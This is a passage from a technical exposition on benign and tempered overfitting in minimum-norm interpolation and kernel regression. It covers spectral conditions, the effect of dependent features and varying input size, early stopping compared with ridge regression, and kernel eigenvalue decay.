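This sum diverges if r_k grows like k ln k, but converges if r_k grows like k ln²k or k^1.01. For k*/n to fall like a power of 1/n, r_k would have to grow like a power of k greater than 1, and the sum would converge. So with a fixed input distribution in infinitely many dimensions, the noise error cannot fall like a power of 1/n.

Power-law spectra can be benign if the exponent changes with n. Bartlett and colleagues show that the spectra k^(−(1+a_n)) are benign exactly when a_n tends to zero more slowly than 1/n. The noise error is then of order a_n. For a true parameter of fixed length, the signal error is at most of order 1/(a_n n), by a sharper bound from Tsigler and Bartlett. With a_n = 1/√n, the noise error is of order 1/√n and the signal error is at most of that order.

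### How much damage the other spectra do

The lower bound σ²/c leaves open whether the excess risk stays finite. Zhou, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression*, answer this with the same risk formula, which they rearrange. The expected squared error on a new label, noise included, is

A · (σ² + Σ κ²λ_iθ_i²/(λ_i + κ)²), where A = 1/(1 − D/n).

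The sum in brackets is the signal that the fit misses, and A amplifies both terms. For the interpolator, A depends only on the spectrum and n.

Zhou and colleagues use A to bound the cost of overfitting, which they define as the interpolator's test error divided by that of the best-tuned ridge regression. A ridge penalty can reduce the amplification, but never below 1. It also raises κ, so the fit misses more signal and the bracket grows. The test error of ridge regression is therefore never below the interpolator's bracket, and the cost of overfitting is at most A. The bound holds for any true parameter and is exact if the labels are pure noise.

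They also bound A in terms of effective ranks. For every k < n with R_k > n,

A ≤ 1/[(1 − k/n)²(1 − n/R_k)].

Unlike the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, this bound has no unspecified constants. In the running example, with k = 10, it gives A ≤ 1.021, so even the best ridge penalty can reduce the test error by at most about 2 per cent. The formula itself gives 1.009.

Zhou and colleagues show that, for a fixed spectrum with infinitely many nonzero eigenvalues, overfitting is benign if the limit of k/r_k as k grows is zero, tempered if it is positive and finite, and catastrophic if it is infinite.

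| Eigenvalues | r_k for large k | Limit of k/r_k | Noise error as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(k ln²(k+1)) | k ln k | 0 | falls like σ²/ln n |
| k^(−1.1) | 10k | 0.1 | settles at 0.1σ² |
| k^(−2) | k | 1 | settles at σ² |
| e^(−k) | 1.6 | infinite | grows without limit |

Overfitting is catastrophic when the eigenvalues decay exponentially, because the total variance in all directions after the n-th is hardly more than the variance in the (n+1)-th alone. The inputs therefore effectively have about n dimensions, which is also the worst dimension for isotropic inputs. The problem stays at the peak of the double descent curve however large n becomes.

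### The theorem for power laws and what it rests on

The entries for the power laws come from a theorem by Mallinar and colleagues. They consider ridge regression with a fixed penalty λ ≥ 0 and a fixed spectrum as n grows. The test error, noise included, tends to

- σ², if λ > 0, or if λ = 0 and the eigenvalues are k^(−1) ln^(−β) k with β > 1;
- ασ², if λ = 0 and the eigenvalues are k^(−α) with α > 1;
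- infinity, if λ = 0 and the ratio of each eigenvalue to the next is at least as large as for the sequence k^(−ln k).

The theorem requires the eigenvalues to have a finite sum and the signal to contribute a finite variance to the labels. The share of that variance from directions with eigenvalues below a threshold must also tend to zero as the threshold does. θ* need not have finite length. Under these conditions κ tends to zero, so the error from the signal does too, leaving only the error from noise.

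The factor α follows from an integration by parts. Let f(x) = 1/(1 + κx^α), which is λ/(λ + κ) for an eigenvalue of rank x. For large n, the equation that defines κ becomes ∫f = n, with the integral taken from zero to infinity, and D becomes ∫f². Integration by parts gives ∫f = −∫xf′, and differentiating f gives −xf′ = α(f − f²). Hence n = α(n − D), so D/n = 1 − 1/α and A = α. Mallinar and colleagues evaluate the two integrals separately and call the simple answer a "pleasant surprise".

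They prove a property of the risk formula, but the formula itself rests on a heuristic. The derivations they rely on use non-rigorous methods from statistical physics and replace the input's coordinates along the eigenvectors with independent normal variables. In their simulations with exact power laws and 10,000 features that were actually normal, the test error at n = 1,024 was close to ασ² across a range of exponents.

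In *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum*, Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024) assume independent sub-Gaussian features that outnumber the n examples by at least a constant factor. They prove that, with high probability, the excess risk lies between two positive constants if the eigenvalues follow a power law, and is at least a constant times n if they fall exponentially. Their constants are not explicit, so the result confirms that overfitting is tempered under a power law but does not confirm the value (α − 1)σ². They also warn that the power-law result can change if the features are not independent. This matters for kernel methods, whose features are all functions of the same few input variables.

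### Cutting the power law off

The eigenvalues can decay more slowly if the number of dimensions is finite, because any finite list of eigenvalues has a finite sum. Suppose λ_k = k^(−α) for k up to p, where p grows with n, and all later eigenvalues are zero. For α between 0 and 1, Bartlett and colleagues prove that these spectra are benign exactly when p grows faster than n and more slowly than n^(1/(1−α)).

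The lower limit on p leaves enough directions to absorb the noise. Up to a constant, the cut-off satisfies k*/n ≈ (n/p)^(1/α − 1), and this ratio goes to zero as p/n goes to infinity. The upper limit preserves the signal, since the eigenvalues sum to about p^(1−α)/(1 − α) and this total variance must stay small compared with n. The table shows both effects for α = 1/2 and n = 1,000, so the upper limit n² is a million. Its values come from the risk formula. The signal has length 1 along the strongest direction, so predicting zero would give a signal error of 1.

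| p | Total variance/n | Noise error | Signal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.16σ² | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 0.6 | 0.023σ² | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 0.003σ² | 0.44 |

The permitted range closes as α approaches zero, the isotropic case. As α approaches 1, the upper limit eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. For α > 1, k* is proportional to n wherever the spectrum ends, so truncation does not make overfitting benign.

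The case α = 1 needs a separate calculation. The eigenvalues from k + 1 to p now sum to about ln(p/k) and their squares to about 1/k. The effective ranks are therefore

r_k ≈ k ln(p/k) and R_k ≈ k ln²(p/k).

The cut-off is about bn/ln(p/n), and n/R_{k*} is about 1/(b ln(p/n)). Both conditions on the noise hold if p/n goes to infinity. Since r_0 is about ln p, the condition on the signal requires only that ln p grow more slowly than n.

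The appendix of the January 2020 version of the paper by Bartlett and colleagues contains a stricter condition, that ln p must also grow faster than √n. This comes from an algebra error. The proof uses the identity R_k = r_k(Σ)²/r_k(Σ²) and correctly finds that r_k(Σ) is of order k ln(p/k) and r_k(Σ²) of order k, but the next line gives R_k as ln²(p/k) instead of k ln²(p/k). The condition would rule out p = n², for which the risk formula gives a noise error of 0.12σ² at n = 1,000 and 0.064σ² at n = 10⁶, falling towards zero. It would also make α = 1 very different from α = 0.99, for which the theorem allows p = n².

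### Stopping before the noise is fitted

If interpolation is not benign, the simplest remedy is to regularise. Any fixed penalty λ > 0 removes the noise error in the limit, by the first part of the theorem of Mallinar and colleagues. A power law has almost no hidden penalty of its own. For α = 2 and n = 1,000, the eigenvalues after the thousandth sum to only 0.001, so even λ = 1 far outweighs them. Setting λ = 1 reduces the noise error from σ² to about 0.024σ², according to the risk formula.

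Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect and takes less computation than reaching the interpolator. In the same example, a few hundred steps t with step size η near 0.3 give ηt = 100. Gradient descent has then fitted directions with eigenvalues well above 0.01 almost completely, and those with eigenvalues well below 0.01 hardly at all. About ten directions count as fitted, so the noise error is roughly 10σ²/1,000 = 0.01σ². The interpolator would take millions of steps to reach and have a noise error a hundred times as large.

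When the eigenvalues fall exponentially, any practical run of gradient descent stops before it reaches the interpolator. Cheng and colleagues show that for normal features, the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ then exceeds the smallest by a factor of order nλ_1/λ_n. With eigenvalues e^(−k) and 1,000 examples, this factor is more than 10⁴³⁰, and gradient descent needs about that many steps.

### Gradient descent against ridge regression

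Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) prove in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* that, for each problem satisfying their assumptions and every ridge penalty, gradient descent has a stopping time at which its excess risk is at most a constant times that of ridge regression. They assume independent sub-Gaussian coordinates, a bounded signal-to-noise ratio, and a true parameter whose components along the eigenvectors have random signs.

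The proof starts from Tsigler and Bartlett's bounds for ridge regression. Wu and colleagues derive the same upper bound for gradient descent, with n/(ηt) in place of the explicit penalty λ. Ridge regression also has a matching lower bound, so the error of gradient descent is larger by at most a constant factor. This argument holds only if the fit uses few directions compared with n. Otherwise, ridge regression has an error of order σ², and gradient descent can match this by taking no steps, because predicting zero has an error of at most a constant times σ² when the signal is not too strong.

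Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani had proved in 2019 that gradient descent has at most 1.69 times the risk of ridge regression, but only when the true parameter has no preferred direction on average. In that case, well-tuned ridge regression is already optimal, so gradient descent cannot improve on it.

For other true parameters, gradient descent can be far better, because it fits the strong components of the labels more completely. If an eigenvalue μ_j of XXᵀ is ten times λ and the two methods have matching penalties, ridge regression leaves 9 per cent of the label component along the corresponding eigenvector unfitted, while gradient descent leaves 0.005 per cent. Ridge regression needs a lower penalty to recover a strong signal more fully, and it then fits more noise.

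Wu and colleagues work out the consequences for power laws. They take eigenvalues of at most order k^(−a), with a > 1, and measure how the signal is distributed with a number r ≥ 0 for which

λ_1^(1−2r) θ_1² + λ_2^(1−2r) θ_2² + …

stays below a constant. For r = 0 this only limits the variance that the signal adds to the labels, for r = 1/2 it limits the length of θ*, and a larger r confines the signal more closely to strong directions. No method can guarantee an excess risk that falls faster than n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)) for all problems in such a class. Gradient descent achieves this rate for every a and r if it stops when ηt = n^(a/(1+2ar)).

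The table gives the exponent of n in the guaranteed excess risk for a = 2. The third method is stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once and halves its step size every n/ln n steps. Its rates hold up to logarithmic factors.

| Signal | Gradient descent | Ridge regression | One-pass SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1 (much of it in weak directions) | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| r = 0.5 | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
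| r = 2 (almost all in strong directions) | −0.89 | −0.80 | −0.89 |

Ridge regression stops improving once r exceeds 1, because it always shrinks the strong directions a little. Statisticians call this saturation. One-pass SGD falls behind if r is below (a − 1)/(2a), here 0.25. A signal in weak directions then takes so many steps to learn that the optimal stopping time ηt exceeds n, and SGD runs out of examples.

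### Gradient descent against one pass of SGD

One-pass SGD can also do better than gradient descent, as Wu and colleagues show with an example from the theory of benign overfitting. The spectrum has one strong eigenvalue, n^(−0.9), and at least n² weak ones that add up to about 1. The signal lies along the strong direction with length n^0.45, so it adds a variance of 1 to the labels. The spectrum satisfies all three benign conditions, since r_0/n is about n^(−0.1), k* is 1 and the tail has far more than n directions. The excess risk of the interpolator therefore goes to zero, but very slowly. The hidden penalty from the tail leaves a share 1/(1 + n^0.1) of the signal unlearned, which gives an excess risk of order n^(−0.2). This happens even if the labels contain no noise, and stopping early only makes it worse.

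One-pass SGD avoids the hidden penalty because it uses each example only once. In gradient descent, the tail parameters gradually fit part of each training label. This shrinks the training error and therefore the gradient, so the head stops learning before it has recovered the whole signal. In one-pass SGD, what the tail has fitted to earlier examples has almost no effect on the prediction for a new one, so the head keeps learning from nearly the full error. Wu and colleagues prove that the excess risk of SGD in this problem is at most of order (ln n)/n.

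With the step sizes in the theorem, one-pass SGD has a lower excess risk than gradient descent run to interpolation only when n exceeds about 10³⁰. SGD leaves about exp(−n^0.1/(2 ln n)) of the signal unlearned, which at n = 1,000 gives an excess risk of about 0.75, compared with 0.11 for gradient descent. The example shows that neither method is always better, but it gives no reason to prefer one-pass SGD on a data set of realistic size.

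Gradient descent is at most a constant factor worse than SGD if the spectrum falls quickly and without large gaps. The precise condition is that, for every threshold below λ_1, the sum of the eigenvalues under the threshold, divided by the threshold, is at most a constant times the number of eigenvalues above it. This is nearly the same as requiring r_k to be at most a constant times k. Power laws and exponential spectra satisfy the condition, but the borderline spectrum and the example above do not. The guarantee therefore covers the spectra on which interpolation is tempered or catastrophic.

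These comparisons assume that gradient descent stops at the best time for each problem, which in practice one has to estimate, for instance from held-out data. They also exclude negative ridge penalties, which can reduce the error on spectra with a long flat tail. Wu and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent could match negative penalties too, with step sizes between n/μ_1 and 2n/μ_1, at which the parameters overshoot but the training loss still falls.

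Multi-pass SGD that uses every example once per pass includes one-pass SGD and gradient descent as special cases. It equals one-pass SGD if it stops after the first pass, and approaches gradient descent if its steps are very small. With the best settings it is therefore at least as good as either. Wu and colleagues leave open whether it can beat the better of the two by more than a constant factor, and whether some other way of reusing the data would do better still. How the data is reused matters, because SGD that draws examples at random with replacement is no better than gradient descent.

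## Inputs whose size varies from example to example

Overfitting can be harmless on one data set and damaging on another with the same covariance matrix, and therefore the same spectrum. This can happen when the tail of an input, its part in the low-variance directions, is much shorter for some inputs than for others.

In the running example, the million tail coordinates contribute about 100 to the squared length of every input. To let this contribution vary, as some photographs contain more fine detail than others, we multiply all the tail coordinates of each input i by a random factor g_i, which is independent of everything else and has mean square 1. The ten head coordinates are unchanged.

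Multiplying all of an input's tail coordinates by the same independent random factor g, with E[g²] = 1, preserves their variances and keeps different coordinates uncorrelated. The covariance matrix therefore does not change, and neither do the three quantities in the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues. If g is bounded, the inputs also remain sub-Gaussian. But the tail coordinates are no longer independent, because they share the factor g. If many of an input's tail coordinates are small, g is probably small, so the others tend to be small as well.

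### How short tails distort the fit

Let U hold the tails before the change, and let G be the diagonal matrix of the factors g_i, so that T = GU. All eigenvalues of UUᵀ lie between about 94 and 106. With the tail sum s = 100, this gives

TTᵀ = G UUᵀ G ≈ s · diag(g_1², …, g_n²).

Suppose that the head parameters leave a residual e_i on example i. The smallest tail parameters that fit all the residuals have squared norm eᵀ(TTᵀ)⁻¹e, which is about (e_1²/g_1² + … + e_n²/g_n²)/s. The minimum-norm interpolator makes the squared norm of head and tail together as small as possible, so its head parameters approximately minimise

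e_1²/g_1² + … + e_n²/g_n² + s‖θ_head‖².

This is ridge regression with the same hidden penalty as before, but example i now has weight 1/g_i². Inputs with short tails get large weights because correcting a prediction on them requires large tail parameters.

The m = 10⁶ tail directions all have eigenvalue s/m. Multiplying the squared norm of the tail parameters by this eigenvalue gives their contribution to the excess risk, (e_1²/g_1² + … + e_n²/g_n²)/m. The residuals are mostly noise, so the noise error from the tail is about

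σ² · (n/m) · E[g²] · E[1/g²].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[g²] · E[1/g²] is at least 1, so varying the tail lengths never reduces this error. The unequal weights also increase the head's noise error, because the regression relies on fewer examples. Without the penalty, that error is 10σ²/n times E[1/g⁴]/E[1/g²]².

The table gives the results for n = 1,000, including the effect of the penalty. In rows with two values, each value has probability one half.

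| g² | E[1/g²] | Noise error from the tail | Noise error from the head | Share of the signal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 1 | 1 | 0.001σ² | 0.008σ² | 91% |
| uniform between 0.5 and 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.001σ² | 0.009σ² | 92% |
| 1.9 or 0.1 | 5.3 | 0.005σ² | 0.017σ² | 98% |
| 1.999 or 0.001 | 500 | 0.49σ² | 0.02σ² | 99.98% |
| 2 or 0 | infinite | no interpolator | no interpolator | no interpolator |

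Mild variation in input size has little effect, so independent coordinates are sufficient for benign overfitting but not necessary. With factors of 1.999 and 0.001, however, the noise error is more than fifty times that of the running example, even though the covariance is the same.

We can also see this by dividing the equation x_iᵀθ = y_i by g_i, which does not change its solutions. All tails then have about the same length again, but the noise in the label of a short-tailed input is about 32 times as large.

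The advantage of the heavy weights is that the fit keeps almost the whole signal, because the hidden penalty of 100 is negligible next to a total weight of about 500,000. If σ² is less than about 1.7 per cent of ‖θ*‖², the data with uneven tails give a lower excess risk than the running example.

This damage can persist as n grows. In one example, there are n² weak directions, each with eigenvalue 100/n², and g² is 1/n or 2 − 1/n with equal probability. The covariance satisfies all three benign conditions and the inputs are sub-Gaussian with a fixed constant, but the noise error stays near σ²/2 for every n.

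### Inputs with no tail at all

Even one input without a tail, out of 1,000, can noticeably increase the error. If j inputs have no tail, the ten head parameters alone must fit their j noisy labels exactly. The other examples estimate all ten parameters about equally well, so this resembles interpolation with isotropic inputs in ten dimensions. For normally distributed inputs and j up to 8, the formula for that case gives an increase of about σ² · j/(9 − j) in the expected noise error, which is 0.125σ² for one such input and 1.25σ² for five. With nine or ten, the expected error is infinite, and with more than ten there is generally no interpolator.

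Tsigler and Bartlett use a similar construction, which they call well known, to show that sub-Gaussian inputs are not enough. They multiply each whole input by √2 or by zero, with equal probability. The new inputs are still sub-Gaussian and have the same covariance, but XXᵀ is singular with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

When no interpolator exists, gradient descent from zero converges to the least-squares solution with the smallest norm. In the last row of the table, this solution fits the head parameters to the roughly 500 inputs without tails by ordinary regression, and uses the tail parameters to fit the other labels exactly. Its excess risk is about 0.02σ², far less than in the row with factors 1.999 and 0.001. Inputs with very short tails do more harm than inputs with none because they can be fitted exactly, but only with huge parameters.

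Stopping early avoids most of this damage. With g² equal to 1.999 or 0.001 and a step size of 1, gradient descent takes about 70,000 steps to reduce the error on the short-tailed examples to a thousandth of its initial value. After 100 steps, it has fitted the signal and the long-tailed examples but only about 1 per cent of the remaining noise on the short-tailed ones, and the excess risk is about 0.02σ².

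A ridge penalty also reduces the noise error. With λ = 10, a tenth of the tail sum, the error falls from 0.51σ² to 0.018σ², and the fit still keeps 98 per cent of the signal.

### The condition-number assumption

In their proof, Tsigler and Bartlett assume, instead of independence, that with high probability the matrix A = TTᵀ + λI is positive definite and its condition number, the ratio of its largest to smallest eigenvalue, is at most a constant L. They also assume that the inputs are sub-Gaussian, meaning that once the inputs are whitened (rescaled to variance 1 in every direction), their component along any unit vector is sub-Gaussian, with the same constant for every such vector.

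Their proof starts from an identity that holds for any data for which A is invertible:

θ̂_head + HᵀA⁻¹Hθ̂_head = HᵀA⁻¹y.

This is a weighted ridge regression on the head, with weights given by A⁻¹. With λ = 0 and A ≈ s · diag(g_i²), it gives the weights derived above. If the eigenvalues of A are within a constant factor of each other, the weights are nearly equal, and the head's error is close to that of ordinary ridge regression.

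The rest of the argument needs only two probabilistic conditions. The covariance of the k head coordinates, estimated from n examples, must be close to the true covariance, and sums of n independent terms must be close to their means. Both conditions hold under assumptions much weaker than sub-Gaussian inputs, though with a larger probability of failure.

Tsigler and Bartlett also prove an upper bound that holds for any condition number, but they do not expect it to be tight. The bound depends on the square of the condition number, which is about 2,000 with factors 1.999 and 0.001. The bound on the noise error is then more than 40,000σ², times an unspecified constant, while the actual error is about 0.5σ². A large condition number can also be harmless. If one input in a thousand has a squared tail length 100 times the average, the condition number exceeds 100, but the noise error from the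 tail rises by only about a tenth and the noise error from the head barely changes, because long-tailed inputs get little weight.

### The small-ball condition

If the condition number of TTᵀ is at most L, the inputs must have tails of similar length. The diagonal entries of TTᵀ are the squared tail lengths, and the diagonal entries of any symmetric matrix lie between its smallest and largest eigenvalues. The largest squared tail length is therefore at most L times the smallest.

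For sub-Gaussian inputs, the upper limit on the largest eigenvalue follows from the other assumptions, so the remaining requirement concerns short tails. Tsigler and Bartlett prove that the condition number is at most L, with probability at least 1 − δ − ce^(−n/c), if (λ + s)/(nλ_{k+1}) is at least L² and a random tail t satisfies

λ + ‖t‖² ≥ (c/L)(λ + E‖t‖²)

with probability at least (1 − δ)^(1/n). This is a small-ball condition, because it limits the probability that the tail lies in a small ball around zero. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, at most about one input in 100,000 may violate it. It has to be this strict because all n inputs must satisfy it at once. A condition of the same form is also necessary, though with a different constant.

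The penalty λ appears on both sides, so a positive penalty makes the condition easier to meet. In the example with factors 1.999 and 0.001, setting λ = 10 reduces the condition number from about 2,000 to 21.

Tsigler and Bartlett also bound the condition number without sub-Gaussian inputs, using a 2017 theorem by Guédon and colleagues. They assume that tail lengths stay within a constant factor of a fixed value and that the tail's component along any direction takes extreme values with polynomially decaying probability, with an exponent h greater than 4. A modified effective rank must also be large compared with n. The probability of failure then contains a term of order n^(1−h/4), which for h = 8 falls only as 1/n. Tight bounds on the excess risk would still require showing that the condition number is bounded at the right cut-off k*. In the sub-Gaussian case, this step uses an upper bound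 on the tail matrix that follows from the inputs' light-tailed distribution.

### Small-ball assumptions without concentration

Shang (2021), in *Benign overfitting without concentration*, assumes neither independent coordinates nor light tails. For every k-dimensional subspace F and every point z, the whitened input Z must satisfy

P(‖P_F Z − z‖ ≤ κ√k) ≤ (Cκ)^k,

where P_F is the projection onto F and C is a constant. No projection of the input may therefore concentrate too much near any single point. Shang uses this to show that the smallest singular value of X is not too small, which limits how large the parameters must become to fit the noise. The label noise still has to be sub-Gaussian and independent of the inputs.

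The resulting bound is too weak to prove benign overfitting with noise of fixed size. Shang shows that the smallest singular value is at least a constant times √(n · tr(Σ)/p). In the running example, this lower bound is about 0.33 times the constant, while the true value is close to 10. Shang's worked example has eigenvalues e^(−k) + ε and requires the length of θ*, divided by the noise level, to exceed √(p/(pε + 1)). The bound on the excess risk is then always at least a constant times the noise variance.

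### What the 2026 proofs assume

Two recent papers extend the theory to other norms, and their assumptions also apply to the Euclidean case. Barzilai and Shamir assume independent sub-Gaussian coordinates. They express the smallest norm of tail parameters that fit a residual e as the maximum of eᵀα over all α with ‖Tᵀα‖ ≤ 1 (for other norms, the dual norm replaces the length of Tᵀα). They use independence to show that this set of α is nearly a ball, so the norm needed to fit a residual depends almost entirely on the residual's length.

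For the Euclidean norm, the set is an ellipsoid, and in the example with factors 1.999 and 0.001 its longest axis is about 45 times its shortest. Barzilai and Shamir note that their method extends to milder assumptions, possibly with worse bounds. Their bound is already loose for the Euclidean norm because it contains the fourth root of the ratio of the head's effective rank to n. In the running example this root is about 0.32, while the corresponding term in the sharper theory is 10/1,000.

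*Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* proves its results under three alternative assumptions:

- **Convex concentration.** Any convex function of the whitened inputs that changes no faster than its argument stays within a constant distance of its mean, with sub-Gaussian tails. Coordinates may depend on each other, but the head must be independent of the tail.
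- **Weak moments.** The coordinates are independent, and for the Euclidean norm their moments need to be bounded only up to an order slightly above four. The noise needs a bounded fourth moment.
- **Log-concavity.** The logarithm of the density is concave, as for a uniform distribution on a convex set.

Heavy-tailed coordinates are harmless if they are independent, because their extremes average out. If the tail coordinates in the running example followed a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, the squared tail length would vary by about 0.28 around 100, compared with 0.14 for normal coordinates. A factor shared by all the coordinates does not average out, however many there are.

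Convex concentration rules out even the mild variation that was harmless in the table above. The length of an input's whitened tail is a convex function of the kind described. If g² is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5, that length ranges from about 707 to 1,225, so it does not stay within a constant distance of its mean. The next table gives the result of this test for each assumption.

| Assumption about the inputs | Allows dependent coordinates | Allows g² between 0.5 and 1.5 |
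|---|---|---|
| Independent sub-Gaussian coordinates | no | no |
| Sub-Gaussian inputs, bounded condition number | yes | yes |
| Similar tail lengths, moments above order four | yes | yes |
| Weak small-ball condition | yes | yes |
| Convex concentration | yes, if head and tail are independent | no |
| Independent coordinates, weak moments | no | no |
| Log-concave density | yes | no |

### Lower bounds

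The lower bounds on the excess risk still need stronger assumptions than the upper bounds. Tsigler and Bartlett prove their lower bound on the noise error only for independent coordinates. Their proof, like that of Bartlett and colleagues, requires each coordinate to be independent of the matrix formed from the others.

When all eigenvalues of Σ are equal, a simpler argument works without assuming independence. The noise error is then σ²λ_1 times the sum of 1/μ_j, where the μ_j are the eigenvalues of XXᵀ. If the total of the μ_j is fixed, this sum is smallest when they are all equal. Their total is the sum of the squared input lengths, which is about nλ_1p if the average squared length is close to its mean. The noise error is therefore at least about σ²n/p.

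The lower bound on the signal error requires a bounded condition number, random signs for the entries of θ*, and whitened coordinates that are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. It does not require the coordinates to be independent. For dependent coordinates, the upper bound may overestimate the noise error. Tsigler and Bartlett expect such overestimates to be rare because even independence does not improve their upper bound.

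Label noise that depends on the inputs is a separate problem. Tsigler and Bartlett cite a 2022 example by Shamir in which such noise makes their bounds fail, even though the condition number is bounded.

Dependent coordinates also arise in kernel regression, where the noise lower bound for independent coordinates does not apply. The upper bound applies only if one can show that the tail matrix has a bounded condition number.

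## Kernel regression on inputs of fixed dimension

Kernel regression is linear regression on a list of features computed from each input, such as its powers or sines. Even if the input is a single number, the list can be infinite, so the model can interpolate any labels. When the number of input dimensions d stays fixed and the number of training examples n grows, the excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolators of common kernels stays above zero. Benign overfitting can occur if d grows with n, or if the kernel contains a very narrow spike.

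### Linear regression on computed features

Let φ(x) be the list of features of the input x, and the model be f(x) = φ(x)ᵀθ. The rows of the data matrix are now φ(x_1), …, φ(x_n). The proof that gradient descent from zero reaches the minimum-norm interpolator uses only linear algebra on the span of these rows, so it still holds, even with infinitely many features.

Because θ remains a combination of the rows, the fitted function has the form

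f̂(x) = a_1K(x, x_1) + … + a_nK(x, x_n), where K(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x′).

The function K is the kernel. We fit the labels by solving n linear equations for the coefficients a_i, without computing the features. Two common choices are the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖/w) and the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/w²), where w is the bandwidth.

The norm of θ usually measures how rough the function f is. For example, the kernel K(x, x′) = min(x, x′) on inputs between 0 and 1 has sine waves as its features, √(2λ_k) sin((k − ½)πx), with eigenvalues λ_k = 1/((k − ½)π)² when the inputs are uniformly distributed. For functions with f(0) = 0, the squared norm of θ equals the integral of f′(x)². The minimum-norm interpolator therefore runs in straight lines from the origin through each data point in turn and stays flat after the last one.

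The noise error of this interpolator averages exactly 2σ²/3 for every n, so adding examples does not reduce it. Between two neighbouring points the average is 2σ²/3, as in the thermometer example. It is σ²/3 in the first gap, where one end is fixed at zero, and σ² in the last gap, where the curve is flat. All n + 1 gaps have the same expected length, so the overall average is 2σ²/3.

### The neural tangent kernel

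The training of some very wide networks can be approximated by linear regression on the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. This regression is also a kernel method, and its kernel is called the neural tangent kernel. Barzilai and Shamir (2023), in *Generalization in Kernel Regression Under Realistic Assumptions*, explain that, with suitable starting weights and step sizes, the gap between the network and its linear approximation during training shrinks like one over the square root of the width. If its output starts at zero, a very wide network trained to zero error therefore ends close to the minimum-norm interpolator for this kernel. Most results concern networks with the ReLU activation, max(0, t).

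### Dependent features and a spectrum that falls too fast

Kernel features are far from independent. With the kernel min(x, x′), the first feature determines x, and therefore all the other features. The features also need not be sub-Gaussian. For a Gaussian kernel with normally distributed one-dimensional inputs, Barzilai and Shamir choose a bandwidth for which the features, rescaled to variance 1, have third moments that grow exponentially with the feature index.

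The spectrum is also unfavourable to benign overfitting. On a d-dimensional region, the features behave roughly like waves, and the number of waves with frequency up to m grows like m^d, so the k-th feature has a frequency of about k^(1/d). The Fourier transform of the Laplace kernel falls as the frequency to the power −(d + 1), so its eigenvalues fall like k^(−(1+1/d)). Those of the Gaussian kernel fall much faster, roughly like exp(−k^(2/d)). For inputs on a sphere with a d-dimensional surface, the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network fall at the same rate as those of the Laplace kernel.

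Mallinar and colleagues apply their theorem for power laws to these spectra. For the Laplace and ReLU kernels, it gives a noise error of σ²/d, which is 0.1σ² in ten dimensions however many examples there are. For the Gaussian kernel, the error grows without limit as the number of examples increases. They know of no standard kernel in finite dimensions whose eigenvalues fall slowly enough for benign overfitting.

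They tested this on inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere, with labels that were pure noise, so the best prediction was always zero. As n grew, the error of the interpolating Laplace kernel levelled off, and that of the interpolating Gaussian kernel eventually rose. With a small ridge penalty, the error of the Gaussian kernel went to zero. In higher dimensions, the error of the interpolating Gaussian kernel started to rise only at larger n, so a method that is catastrophic in the limit may look harmless at a realistic n.

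### How far the Gaussian formula can mislead

The theorem of Mallinar and colleagues comes from a formula that treats the features as independent normal variables. The kernel min(x, x′) is a simple test of the formula because its eigenvalues fall like k^(−2). For large n, the formula gives a noise error of σ², while the exact value is 2σ²/3, so it predicts the right kind of overfitting but overstates the noise error by 50%.

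For a slightly smoother kernel, the formula gets even the kind of overfitting wrong. Suppose the squared norm is the integral of f″(x)², so the interpolator is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. The eigenvalues then fall like k^(−4), and the formula gives 3σ². But when two inputs are a small distance g apart and their labels differ by about σ, the curve must have a slope of about σ/g between them. It cannot turn sharply afterwards, because a sharp turn has a large second derivative, so it overshoots until the next input, typically about 1/n away.

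When two neighboring inputs are a distance g apart, the overshoot is of order σ/(gn). Among n random inputs, the closest pair is about 1/n² apart, so the overshoot there is of order nσ. It extends over a length of about 1/n and therefore adds order nσ² to the noise error. The overfitting is catastrophic even though the spectrum is a power law. Linear interpolation avoids this overshoot because the steep line between two close inputs ends at the second one.

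Close pairs of inputs also affect the matrix of kernel values K(x_i, x_j), which plays the role of XXᵀ. For the kernel min(x, x′), if two inputs are a distance g apart, the matrix's smallest eigenvalue is at most g/2. At n = 1,000 this bound is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, whereas independent features would give an eigenvalue of order nλ_n, or 10⁻⁴. Cheng and colleagues saw the smallest eigenvalue collapse in this way in experiments with sine and cosine features. It also collapsed for a Laplace kernel on normally distributed inputs, but the test error stayed bounded, so a tiny eigenvalue does not prove that overfitting is catastrophic.

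Their other experiment compared two kernels on a two-dimensional disk. As n grew, the error stayed bounded for the Laplace kernel but kept growing for the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, although the eigenvalues of both kernels follow a power law. Barzilai and Shamir found similar growth on the disk for the kernel that describes a wide three-layer network when only its last layer is trained. They plotted the median over 100 repetitions because some errors were extreme, as would happen if some pairs of inputs were close together. Cheng and colleagues leave open why the Laplace and neural tangent kernels behave so differently.

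The formula is much more reliable with a ridge penalty. *A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression* (Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues, 2024) proves that once the penalty is at least of order nλ_n, the same upper bounds on the error hold for dependent kernel features as for independent ones. In the paper's experiments with such penalties, sine features, normal features and random signs gave the same learning curves for n between 100 and 1,000. The equivalence fails without the penalty. The formula was therefore least reliable for exact interpolation, the case in which Mallinar and colleagues found tempered and catastrophic overfitting.

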